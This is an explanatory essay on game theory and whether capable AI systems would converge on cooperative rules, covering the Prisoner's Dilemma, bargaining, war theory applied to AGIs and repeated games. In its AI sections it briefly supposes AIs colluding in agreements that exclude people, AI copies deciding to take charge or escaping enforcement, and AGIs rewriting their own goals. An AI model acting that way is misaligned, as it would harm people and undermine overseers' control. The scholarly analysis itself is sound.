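# Would capable AI systems converge on cooperative norms and Pareto-improving rule changes?

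## What a Pareto-improving rule change is

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In some of these situations, every party chooses sensibly but the result is one that none of them wanted. Different rules would often have been better for all of them, so each seems to have a reason to change the rules. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect very capable AI systems to notice and act on such opportunities, whatever their goals, and so to settle on cooperative norms and better rules among themselves.

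Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, calls the strongest version of this expectation the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most tasks). He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that, under this hypothesis, skill at cooperating would grow with general ability until AI systems could together solve the world's coordination problems. Dafoe offers it as a hypothesis to test and gives several reasons to doubt it. Much depends on how the hypothesis is stated, and most of the terms used to state it come from one small game.

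### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation and in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge.

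A game in the technical sense consists of players, the actions open to each player, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player wants an outcome. A robber who stays silent cooperates with the other robber, and one who confesses defects. The payoffs below, with Row's first in each pair, match those in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment.

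| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore Row's best choice whatever Column does, which game theorists call a dominant action. The game is symmetrical, so Column defects too, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

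On this standard analysis, extra intelligence does not help. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so a player with a perfect model of its opponent still defects. Intelligence could help the two players only in some way other than choosing a better move.

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement when it makes at least one party better off and none worse off, by each party's own preferences. An outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible, and the efficient outcomes together form the Pareto frontier. Mutual defection is inefficient, since both players prefer mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes are all efficient, including the two lopsided ones. Moving from (3, 0) to (2, 2), for example, would leave Row a point worse off. Efficiency is therefore a weak standard,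 since an outcome can meet it while leaving one player with nothing. It also doesn't require comparing Row's points with Column's, so it applies even to agents whose goals have no common measure.

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by not cooperating, although all gain if all cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call the Prisoner's Dilemma a strict social dilemma because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. They call two related games partial dilemmas because defecting is better only against some choices. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight. This gives two equilibria. Each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves, and the payoffs don't determine which they will reach.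 In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Both hunters prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the other will go after it does better to hunt hare.

### Changing the game instead of the move

A rule change alters the game itself, by changing the permitted actions, the information players have, or the payments and penalties for what they do. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes one kind, called disarmament, in which players take turns giving up some of their options in a way the others can verify. Other rule changes keep the same options but change the payoffs.

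A rule change is Pareto-improving for a stated group if the new game's predicted outcome is at least as good as the old game's for every member, and better for at least one. Let $G$ be the old game, $G'$ the new one, $o(\cdot)$ the predicted outcome and $u_i$ the payoff to member $i$. The condition is that $u_i(o(G')) \ge u_i(o(G))$ for every $i$ in the group, with strict inequality for at least one.

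Take a rule under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator an amount t. The lone defector's payoff falls from 3 to 3 − t and the lone cooperator's rises from 0 to t, while the two symmetrical outcomes stay as they were. If Column cooperates, Row compares 2 with 3 − t, and cooperation wins when t is greater than 1. If Column defects, Row compares t with 1, and cooperation again wins when t is greater than 1. Above that threshold cooperation is dominant for both players. Below it defection remains dominant and the rule changes nothing that anyone does. With t = 1.5 the game becomes:

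| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Both players now cooperate and each gets 2 instead of 1, so the rule is Pareto-improving for the pair. Since nobody defects, no transfer ever takes place. The rule also adds no wealth, because the outcomes where only one player defects total 3 points with or without it.

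Willis and colleagues get the same result with a different contract. Each player agrees in advance to keep a share of its own payoff and give the rest to the other. With the payoffs used here, cooperation becomes dominant once each keeps less than two thirds, and if each keeps exactly half, the new payoffs are those in the table above. Willis and colleagues state that such a contract needs a currency that all players value equally and binding agreements (how agents might make agreements binding is a separate problem). The payment rule needs both of these, and also someone who can tell who defected. Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only when the action that is best for the group is dominant for each member. Under a rule that meets this standard, players don't have to guess what the others will do, but few realistic rules meet it.

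### Three things the definition leaves open

Applying the definition requires specifying who is in the group, what the baseline is, and how the agents will play under both the old and new rules.

Even in Tucker's story, whether a rule change is Pareto-improving depends on who is counted. A rule that keeps both robbers silent makes them better off, but the prosecutor loses two serious convictions, and we can't tell from the payoff table whether the prosecutor should count.

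Whether a rule change is Pareto-improving depends on the baseline, which is the arrangement we compare the new rule with. So far the baseline has been the bare Prisoner's Dilemma, and from there both players would welcome the payment rule. Suppose instead that the existing rules already oblige Column to cooperate and leave Row free. Row defects and gets 3, and Column gets 0. If the payment rule replaces that arrangement, both players will cooperate, which raises Column's payoff from 0 to 2 but lowers Row's from 3 to 2. Row therefore has good reason to resist the change.

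The prediction of play is the least visible of the three inputs and probably matters most. People do not always play the equilibrium. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues, for example, did not defect in every one of their hundred rounds. If two agents already cooperate without a rule, the payment rule brings them no benefit.

The new game can be just as hard to predict. Suppose the lone defector still pays 1.5, but the money goes to a third party. The lone defector now gets 1.5, and the lone cooperator gets 0, as it did before the rule. Cooperation is the best reply to cooperation (2 rather than 1.5), and defection is the best reply to defection (1 rather than 0). The fine has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt with two equilibria. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect expects 1 from cooperating and 1.25 from defecting, and so defects. Whether this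 version of the rule is Pareto-improving for the two players depends on which equilibrium we expect them to reach.

### Winners who could pay and winners who do pay

Very few changes in public policy leave nobody worse off, and economists have long used a looser test. In *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in a dictionary of economics and law, Feldman traces it to two 1939 papers by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Under this test, a change is desirable if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay the compensation. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. He thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question, on which an economist as such had little to say.

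The same small game shows the difference. Under mutual defection, each player gets 1. The one-sided rule that obliges only Column to cooperate raises Row's payoff to 3 and lowers Column's to 0. Row could give Column 1.5, which would leave both better off than before, so the change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. But if Row makes no transfer, Column is worse off and has no self-interested reason to agree. Feldman notes that an actual Pareto improvement would win unanimous support. An argument based on each agent's self-interest can rely on that unanimity, but not when some agents lose so that others can gain.

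The looser test can also give contradictory results. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change raises the supply of one good and lowers that of another, both the change and its reversal can pass. This can't happen with an actual Pareto improvement, because reversing it would make anyone who gained from it worse off.

### Norms, rules and institutions

Unlike the payment rule, which works through payoffs, a norm works through expectations. Agents expect a pattern of behaviour from one another and sustain it by how they respond to breaches. Willis and colleagues give the example of littering. Nothing physically prevents it, but a neighbour will probably object, and that is usually enough to deter people. The researchers also caution that some norms, such as certain norms about gender roles, do a society no good, and that new norms are hard to establish.

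In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) use the word institution for social structures that promote cooperation, from informal ones such as norms to formal ones such as legal systems. It helps to distinguish formal institutions from norms and rules. On a busy road, the custom of letting one car in from a side street is a norm, a congestion charge is a rule, and the authority that sets and collects the charge is an institution. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a navigation app could steer a population of drivers to a pattern that is a Pareto improvement on ordinary traffic, while keeping each driver willing to use the app.

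Agents can adopt a norm without changing the game, just by coming to expect the same behaviour of each other, usually over many encounters. To change a rule, either someone must have the power to change the game, or all the agents must agree to the change and have a way to keep to it. An AI system might be able to do one but not the other.

### Skill and kindness

"Cooperative skill is distinct from a cooperative disposition," Dafoe told 80,000 Hours. By skill he means the ability to find and secure mutual gains, which moves the parties closer to their Pareto frontier. AI systems could have this skill without being generous, and he expects that people who send an AI system to bargain for them will want a faithful delegate rather than a generous one.

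The Prisoner's Dilemma supports his claim. A kind player who valued the other player's points more than half as much as its own would cooperate whatever the other did. Against a selfish opponent, it would get 0 points and the opponent would get 3. A skilled player with no kindness would look for something like the payment rule, and if both players could adopt it, each would get 2.

Agents that care about the world at large can still face this dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. Each fund does better by its own values if it cleans the streets, whatever the other does, so both do this and each ends up with 30,000 units. If both had given to the climate, each would have ended up with 40,000. Neither fund is selfish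 in the ordinary sense, but the small difference between their goals is enough to create the dilemma.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim that capable agents converge on cooperation is only that an efficient equilibrium becomes available to them. Agents who can write contracts, or who will meet again, have options that the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without contracts lacks, and one can prove mathematically that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under some of those options.

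The claim that capable agents would reach that equilibrium is a stronger one. In the Stag Hunt, the good outcome is available from the start, but two cautious hunters still hunt hares. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection even in games with cooperative equilibria, including repeated games. These algorithms adjust to their rewards without reasoning about the game as a whole, so the results are poor evidence about agents that can reason this way. They do show that agents can fail to reach a good equilibrium even when one exists.

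The strongest form of the claim holds that all capable agents would reach the same norms. Efficiency gives this very little support, because different norms can be equally efficient. Driving on the left and driving on the right are equally good for everyone as long as everyone does the same, so two populations of perfectly rational drivers could settle on different sides. Each norm would be efficient within its own population, but drivers who kept to their own norm would collide where the two populations met.

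## The argument that capable agents would converge on such rules

Two players who both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma miss out on two points that they could have had by cooperating. An agent that can use points has a reason to want them, whatever its goals. The argument that capable AI systems would adopt better rules starts from this idea and adds claims about what such systems could do to get the points.

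### Waste as a problem for agents with almost any goal

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal-seeking AI system would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot that cares only about chess. It has a reason to get money because money would buy it chess books and tutors.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. The thesis is that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom includes resources and better technology among these goals. He dislikes the word "drive"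 because it suggests an urge, and most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return without feeling an urge to do it.

Like better technology, a better rule can get an agent more of what it values from the same inputs, as the payment rule did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If points stand for something as general as energy or computing time, an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants thumbtacks should both welcome the rule.

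Bostrom points out that mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers had good instrumental reasons to oppose them because they expected to lose their livelihoods. This caution about technology applies even more to rules. An agent wants resources for itself and doesn't care about the total, so it has a motive to look for Pareto improvements and also for changes that enrich it at someone else's expense. Bostrom also warns that strategic considerations complicate the instrumental reasons of agents who may face powerful rivals, in ways that nobody yet fully understands. Rules matter only where there are several agents, so this warning applies to most of the cases considered here.

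### Bargaining without friction

Economists have worked out conditions under which this kind of waste would disappear. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase discussed a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Suppose the cattle would do $100 of damage and a fence would cost $60. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the rancher builds the fence and saves $40. If it doesn't, the farmer saves $40 by paying for the fence. The fence is built either way, and the law determines only who pays for it. In general, parties with clear property rights and no bargaining costs reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start, a result known as the Coase theorem.

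Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, learning what they want, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Coase stressed that in real life these costs are rarely zero and often prevent the bargain. Optimists about AI can read the theorem as a list of the obstacles that would have to shrink. But the theorem also assumes that someone defines and enforces property rights. The rancher and the farmer negotiate knowing that a court can enforce their rights, and AI agents that answered to no court would need a substitute.

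James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock applied similar reasoning to constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They took unanimous consent as the test of whether a change in the rules is an improvement, since people who expect to lose from a change won't agree to it. Requiring unanimity protects each member from decisions others would force on them, but it also makes decisions slow and difficult, because any member can hold out for a larger share. Buchanan and Tullock therefore thought people might unanimously adopt a constitution that allows everyday decisions with less than unanimous support. They expected agreement to be easier on general rules than on particular decisions, because someone choosing a rule for the long run can't tell which side of future disputes they will be on.

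AI systems that negotiate quickly and with little effort could require unanimity more often, but any of them could still hold out for better terms. Better prediction could even make agreement harder, because an agent that can forecast which rule will favour it has less reason to accept a neutral one.

### What AI systems could do that people can't

The usual argument for Dafoe's super-cooperative AGI hypothesis is that AI systems, unlike people, can copy themselves, might be able to inspect each other's workings, and might even combine their goals.

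Wei Dai, who writes about AI and decision theory, has long defended the last of these possibilities. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares two AIs with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they must pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they will miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have more trouble getting employees to act for the company instead of themselves. Dai suggests that merging might suit AIs much better than companies, since two AIs could create a third to act for both.

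Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be the goals of the two original AIs, and let the new AI maximise $wU_A + (1-w)U_B$, where $0 < w < 1$. The attraction is that any outcome the new AI picks is Pareto efficient for the original two. If another outcome were better for one of them and no worse for the other, it would have a higher weighted sum, and the new AI would have picked it.

Choosing the weight is harder. Suppose A wants paperclips and B wants thumbtacks, and they pool 100 units of metal, each of which makes two paperclips or one thumbtack. With equal weights, the new AI makes 200 paperclips and no thumbtacks. This is efficient, but B would never agree to it. If B gets a weight of more than two thirds, all the metal goes into thumbtacks, and A would refuse for the same reason. They would need another arrangement, such as a guaranteed share of the metal for each goal. Merging solves the enforcement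 problem, but the AIs still have to agree on how to divide the gains.

Dai also expects competition to reward this ability. Coordination costs in a human company grow faster than the company does, which limits its size. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGI would loosen this limit. A country willing to run itself through well-coordinated AGIs could then out-compete countries that were not.

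*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, an online discussion from 2023, opens with doubts about all of this. AI systems may have no explicit goal function to merge. Reading another AI's code might tell an AI about as much as a stranger's brain scan tells a person, unless interpretability (the study of how trained networks work internally) improves a great deal. An AI could test a copy of another AI in a sealed environment, but sealing the environment would be as hard for AIs as it is for people. One reply is that AIs without explicit goals could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. That assumes they can give a successor the values they intend, which people don't yet know how to do reliably.

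Copies of the same agent may still fail to cooperate. One participant in the discussion imagines billions of uploaded copies of the mathematician John von Neumann running on servers around the world, and asks what would happen if they decided that they should be in charge. A sceptic replies that cooperating is not trivial even with a near-copy of yourself, and that each copy would probably end up working for the people closest to it. If each copy wants things for itself, the copies have rival interests even though their code is identical. Copying can also make agreements harder to enforce, because a person who breaks one has a single body that the police can find, while a program might put copies of itself out of reach.

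### The argument in six premises

In this argument, "conflict" means any outcome, from a war to a bad rule that nobody changes, in which the agents are stuck even though they would all prefer another outcome.

1. Conflict is costly to all parties.
2. They know enough about one another.
3. They can bind themselves.
4. They can settle on one improvement.
5. These abilities arrive before irreversible harm.
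6. The group includes those we care about.

If premises 1 to 5 are true, capable agents should reach efficient rules among themselves. Premise 6 doesn't make this outcome more likely, but without it the rest of us have no particular reason to welcome those rules. Dafoe's hypothesis covers at most premises 2 to 4, because it concerns how good AI systems would be at cooperating, not when they would reach that level or who would benefit.

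Much of the theory behind premise 1 comes from the study of war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states would fight when war harms both sides. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) lists his three explanations: states may be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement, may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or may be fighting over something they can't divide.

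Robert Powell, another political scientist, answered the point about indivisible stakes with an example that Clifton restates. Two countries dispute a territory worth $d$ to each. The first country would win a war with probability $p$, and each side would lose $c$ by fighting, so their expected payoffs from war are $pd - c$ and $(1-p)d - c$. If both instead trust a simulator of the war and let one run of it decide who gets the territory, their expected payoffs are $pd$ and $(1-p)d$. With $d = 100$, $p = 0.7$ and $c = 20$, they expect 50 and 10 from fighting, compared with 70 and 30 from using the simulator.

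Replacing the war with a simulation is a Pareto-improving rule change as long as the loser accepts the result. If the row country loses the simulated war, it gets nothing by conceding but can still expect 50 from a real war. The simulation can therefore replace the war only if both countries have committed in advance to accept its result.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, extend Fearon's list to AGIs. They assume agents maximise expected utility (the average of their payoffs, weighted by probability) and argue informally that the extended list is complete. If agents know each other's payoffs, can make commitments that depend on the others' commitments, and can draw lots together, some equilibrium is efficient. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, at least one of those conditions must be missing. If an efficient equilibrium exists but the agents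 don't reach it, either they have coordinated on a worse one or they have wrong expectations about each other. The table matches each cause to the premise it would break.

| Cause of costly conflict | Example | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that agents can't or won't disclose | A country attacks because it expects the other to give up quickly | 2 (knowledge) |
| Inability to commit | A country attacks a neighbour that will soon be stronger and can't credibly promise restraint | 3 (binding) |
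| Stakes that agents can neither divide nor assign by lot | Two countries fight over a holy site | 3 (binding) |
| An inefficient equilibrium although a better one exists | Both hunters in the Stag Hunt go after hares | 4 (settling on one improvement) |
| Miscoordination | Both drivers in Chicken expect the other to swerve | 4 (settling on one improvement) |
| Fear of agents that punish cooperation | An agent defects in case the other would punish it for cooperating | 4 (settling on one improvement) |

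The fit isn't perfect. For instance, Clifton and colleagues treat indivisible stakes as a separate cause, while the table puts them under premise 3 because a lottery is useful only if the loser honours it. They consider the last cause in the table implausible and think agents are unlikely to coordinate on an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. The causes they take seriously are private information, commitment problems and miscoordination.

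The list covers only conflict that leaves everyone in it worse off. Premise 1 fails if some agent doesn't mind the conflict. Clifton and colleagues describe agents that are purely spiteful, and others that would rather punish an opponent forever than accept a settlement they dislike. They think such extremes are unlikely, but milder versions still matter. In Powell's example, war leaves the row country 20 units worse off than the simulator would. If the row country counts each unit the other side has as half a unit lost to itself, war leaves it only 10 units worse off. If it counts each one as a full unit lost, war leaves it no worse off. Clifton and colleagues warn that training could produce spite, since an AI that developers select for beating its opponents gains as much from harming them as from doing better itself.

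Real AI systems may also fall outside the list. Clifton notes in the 2020 agenda that a system with people in the loop, or one trained as a black box, may follow a complicated set of rules of thumb that no utility function describes well. Such a system could enter a costly conflict for reasons not listed in the table, including simple mistakes.

AIs might satisfy the premises with each other but not with people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the same bargaining model of war and finds that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between AI and humanity. He points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and people and AIs analyse information differently. AIs built in similar ways might have less of this trouble with each other. If so, they could reach an agreement that leaves people out, and premise 6 would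 fail even though all the others held.

### Whether the abilities would arrive in time

Premise 5 is about timing, because agents might learn to inspect one another and make binding agreements only after fighting a ruinous war or committing themselves to demands they can't withdraw. Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why even very capable AIs might not have these abilities when they need them.

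One obstacle is competitive pressure. Suppose several AIs can't see into each other but could redesign themselves, or build successors, to be easier to inspect. This work takes time, and an AI that does it may fall behind a rival that spends the same time gaining power. If falling behind is bad enough, the choice is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, which the AIs face before they have the transparency that would help them escape it. The instrumental reasons for avoiding waste are also reasons for avoiding delay. *Rational agents have universal drives* argues that agents prefer to acquire resources quickly, partly to get to them before others do. Clifton and colleagues think this pressure is most plausible early on, while several AIs are still competing for position. It would be much weaker if transparency were easy to achieve, or if developers built it in from the start.

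Destructive ability may also come before cooperative ability. Early AIs might be able to start a disastrous conflict without being able to design a successor, examine an opponent's inner workings, or understand their own thinking well enough to see the conflict coming. During that period, they might be little better than people at sharing information and making commitments. People faced a similar gap with nuclear weapons. The United States tested the first nuclear bomb in 1945, but it and the Soviet Union didn't sign a treaty letting each inspect the other's missile sites until 1987. They avoided nuclear war in the meantime, so gaining destructive ability first doesn't guarantee disaster. But they had four decades to work out an agreement, and competing AIs might have far less time.

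Gradual progress might not help either. Clifton and colleagues point out that if agents became slightly better at making credible commitments, they might commit to threats more often, with greater losses overall. A threat requires only one agent to bind itself, while a treaty usually requires at least two. Agents that steadily improved at binding themselves could therefore become more dangerous to each other before they became less dangerous.

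The remaining reason is limited computation. How willing a complex AI is to fight may depend on too many details to describe briefly. Others could then find out only by running computationally demanding simulations of what it would do in different situations, and they might still be unable to check that what it told them was true. Clifton and colleagues are describing civilisations of complex AIs in the far future. Greater intelligence may not remove this obstacle, because the agents they need to understand also become more complex. In that case, some of the abilities in premise 5 would never develop.

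How much this matters depends on how AI develops. If one system quickly becomes far more powerful than the rest, it has no equal to bargain with. One participant in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* suggests that development could be so fast that the leading AIs are all closely related, in which case they may find it easier to cooperate. The timing premise is most doubtful when several unrelated AIs become powerful gradually and together. Clifton and colleagues think people could improve the odds even then by telling human overseers which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage in an AI, so that early systems don't lock in catastrophic commitments. That could work only with AIs that still follow their overseers. Nobody has shown that cooperative abilities would come too late, but the general argument from intelligence gives no reason to expect them in time.

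### Converging on goals instead of rules

Some writers expect competition to change what AI systems want as well as what they agree to. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that competing AGIs might rewrite their goals until those goals are nearly the same.

An agent normally has a strong reason to keep its goals. A paperclip maximiser will reject a switch to making thumbtacks because the switch would result in fewer paperclips. Miller and colleagues point to an exception when other agents can observe an AI's goals and treat it accordingly. Suppose an AI promises to reward Alice for a favour. Alice won't do the favour if she expects the AI to break its promise, since rewarding her afterwards would gain it nothing. If the AI visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, Alice can trust the promise, and the AI does better even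 by its old goal. Bostrom allows for the same exception. Changing their goals in this way is one method agents could use to bind themselves, as premise 3 requires.

The prediction of convergence also assumes that many AGIs compete for resources they need to survive, that falling slightly behind nearby rivals is fatal, that all of them have the same technology, and that they don't coordinate to reduce the competition. Miller and colleagues imagine that each AGI meets a random partner every day in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two can cooperate reliably only if both show in their goals that they intend to. An AGI gives a fraction $p$ of its goal's weight to influencing others in this way and the rest to what it originally wanted. A higher $p$ brings more resources, and an AGI that holds back dies, so $p$ rises towards 1. If there is a single best goal for surviving, every survivor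 ends up with it. Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility, because the best goal might depend on the other AGIs' goals, so that aggressive and passive AGIs coexist.

This claim is much stronger than convergence on efficient rules. The rancher and the farmer can agree about a fence while one still wants cattle and the other crops, and agents that adopt the payment rule also keep their goals. In Miller and colleagues' scenario, the agents lose nearly all the differences between their goals.

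The scenario also depends on the AGIs failing to find an efficient rule. Suppose an AGI's share of resources depends only on how its $p$ compares with its rivals'. If every AGI sets $p$ at 0.9, each gets the same resources as it would if they had all stopped at 0.5, but its original goal keeps a tenth of the weight instead of half. A cap on $p$ would therefore serve all of their original goals better. Miller and colleagues note that the AGIs might agree on a cap but would each fear that the others were secretly exceeding it. They leave open whether the AGIs would manage to limit $p$. If the AGIs kept to an agreed cap, the fourth condition would fail and there would be less reason to expect their goals to converge.

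Nearly identical goals would not guarantee cooperation either. Two AGIs that both want paperclips can work together, but two that each want their own survival may be enemies.

Miller and colleagues also describe how agents that can rewrite their goals might agree to one improvement after another and end up with a terrible outcome. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and to make it binding each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Both expect to gain by their original goals. A powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new, mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks they can make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they accept, and the AGI that began by wanting only paperclips now opposes them. It could have protected itself by refusing any change that was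 worse by its original goal, but Miller and colleagues point out that a safeguard that made the new goal easier to undo would also give its partner less reason to trust it.

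## Repeated dealings, learning and selection

Agents that expect to meet again can punish defection without a contract or a court, because each can withhold cooperation later. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, many game theorists usually cite repetition to explain why people cooperate more than the analysis of a single Prisoner's Dilemma predicts. Repetition should give AI systems the same incentive to cooperate, whatever their goals. But repetition makes many patterns of behaviour stable, including bad ones, so we also need to know which pattern self-interested agents would end up in.

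### What repetition makes possible

Suppose two players face the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. After every round, they play again with probability $\delta$, the continuation probability. Both use grim trigger, which means they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect in every later round.

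A payoff of 1 in every round adds up to $1/(1-\delta)$ on average, so each of two grim-trigger players expects $2/(1-\delta)$. A player who defects at the start gets 3 immediately and 1 in each later round. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $2 \ge 3 - 2\delta$, or $\delta \ge 1/2$. So if the chance of another round is at least one half, the threat of permanent retaliation makes cooperation a Nash equilibrium.

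This depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they know that round 100 is the last, neither can punish the other for defecting in it, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then change round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The folk theorem extends the result to almost any pattern of play. It got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any average payoffs that the game allows, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player can always defect. Two players could therefore cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, averaging 1.5 each. Or they could repeat a cycle in which both cooperate for three rounds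 and then only Column cooperates for two, which gives Row an average of 2.4 and Column 1.2. When $\delta$ is close to 1, grim retaliation against any departure from the schedule can sustain either pattern.

Constant defection is also an equilibrium at every value of $\delta$, because cooperating with a player who always defects loses a point now and does not change that player's later moves. The folk theorem therefore supports only the weakest version of the convergence claim, that an efficient equilibrium is available. It does not establish whether players will reach it.

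Grim trigger also has a weakness that matters for agents who look for Pareto improvements. After a defection, both players face endless rounds at 1 point each, and both would gain by returning to cooperation. If they expect to do that, the threat of permanent retaliation no longer deters defection. One solution is for the offender to cooperate for one round while the victim defects, after which both cooperate again. The victim gets 3 in that round, so has no reason to skip it. The offender gained 1 point by defecting and loses 2 in the following round if there is one, so this punishment deters defection when $\delta$ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as before. The offender then also does at least as well by accepting the punishment as by defecting again. So the ability to renegotiate needn't destroy cooperation, but it rules out some of the threats that could support it.

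Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe a model of larger groups, by Moon and Conitzer (2015), in which news of a defection spreads through a social network and third parties retaliate too. As the parameters changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from all the players to none. Cooperation that depends only on retaliation can therefore be fragile, even among players who understand the game perfectly.

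### The safer choice and the better one

Whether a player should start with grim trigger depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose each player chooses between grim trigger and always defecting, and $\delta$ is 0.6. The table gives one player's expected total.

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 5 | 1.5 |
| **Always defect** | 4.5 | 2.5 |

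Repetition, like the fine paid to a third party, has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt with two equilibria. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect expects a payoff of 3.25 from grim trigger and 3.5 from always defecting, and so defects.

A strategy is risk-dominant in a game like this if it is the better reply to an opponent who picks between the two at random, with equal chances. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) applies this test to grim trigger. With the payoffs used here, grim trigger gains $(2\delta-1)/(1-\delta)$ over always defecting if the other player also uses it, and loses 1 if the other always defects. A player should therefore choose grim trigger only if it gives the other at least this probability of doing the same:

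$$p^* = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

At $\delta = 1/2$, where cooperation first becomes an equilibrium, $p^*$ is 1, so a player would need to be certain that the other will use grim trigger. It falls to two thirds at $\delta = 0.6$, one half at $\delta = 2/3$ and one ninth at $\delta = 0.9$. Grim trigger is risk-dominant when $\delta$ is above $2/3$. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) calls the range of beliefs from 0 to $p^*$ the basin of attraction for always defecting. According to *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), experimental economists use the size of this range to study when people start to cooperate.

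Only the risk-dominance threshold depends on the payoff for cooperating with a defector. If that payoff falls from 0 to −1, the threshold for risk dominance rises from 2/3 to 3/4. The threshold at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium stays at 1/2, because two grim-trigger players never get that payoff. A rule that compensated agents who cooperated with a defector could therefore make cooperation more likely even if it did not reduce the temptation to defect.

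### Which equilibrium survives in a population

Economists have also modelled agents that don't reason about each other and simply drift towards whatever is working. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which successful strategies spread and random mutations occasionally disturb them. In symmetric games with two equilibria like those in the table, the population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant one when mutations are rare enough. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players respond to an incomplete sample of what others have done and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are rare, they too typically spend almost all their time at one equilibrium, which in games of this kind is again the risk-dominant one.

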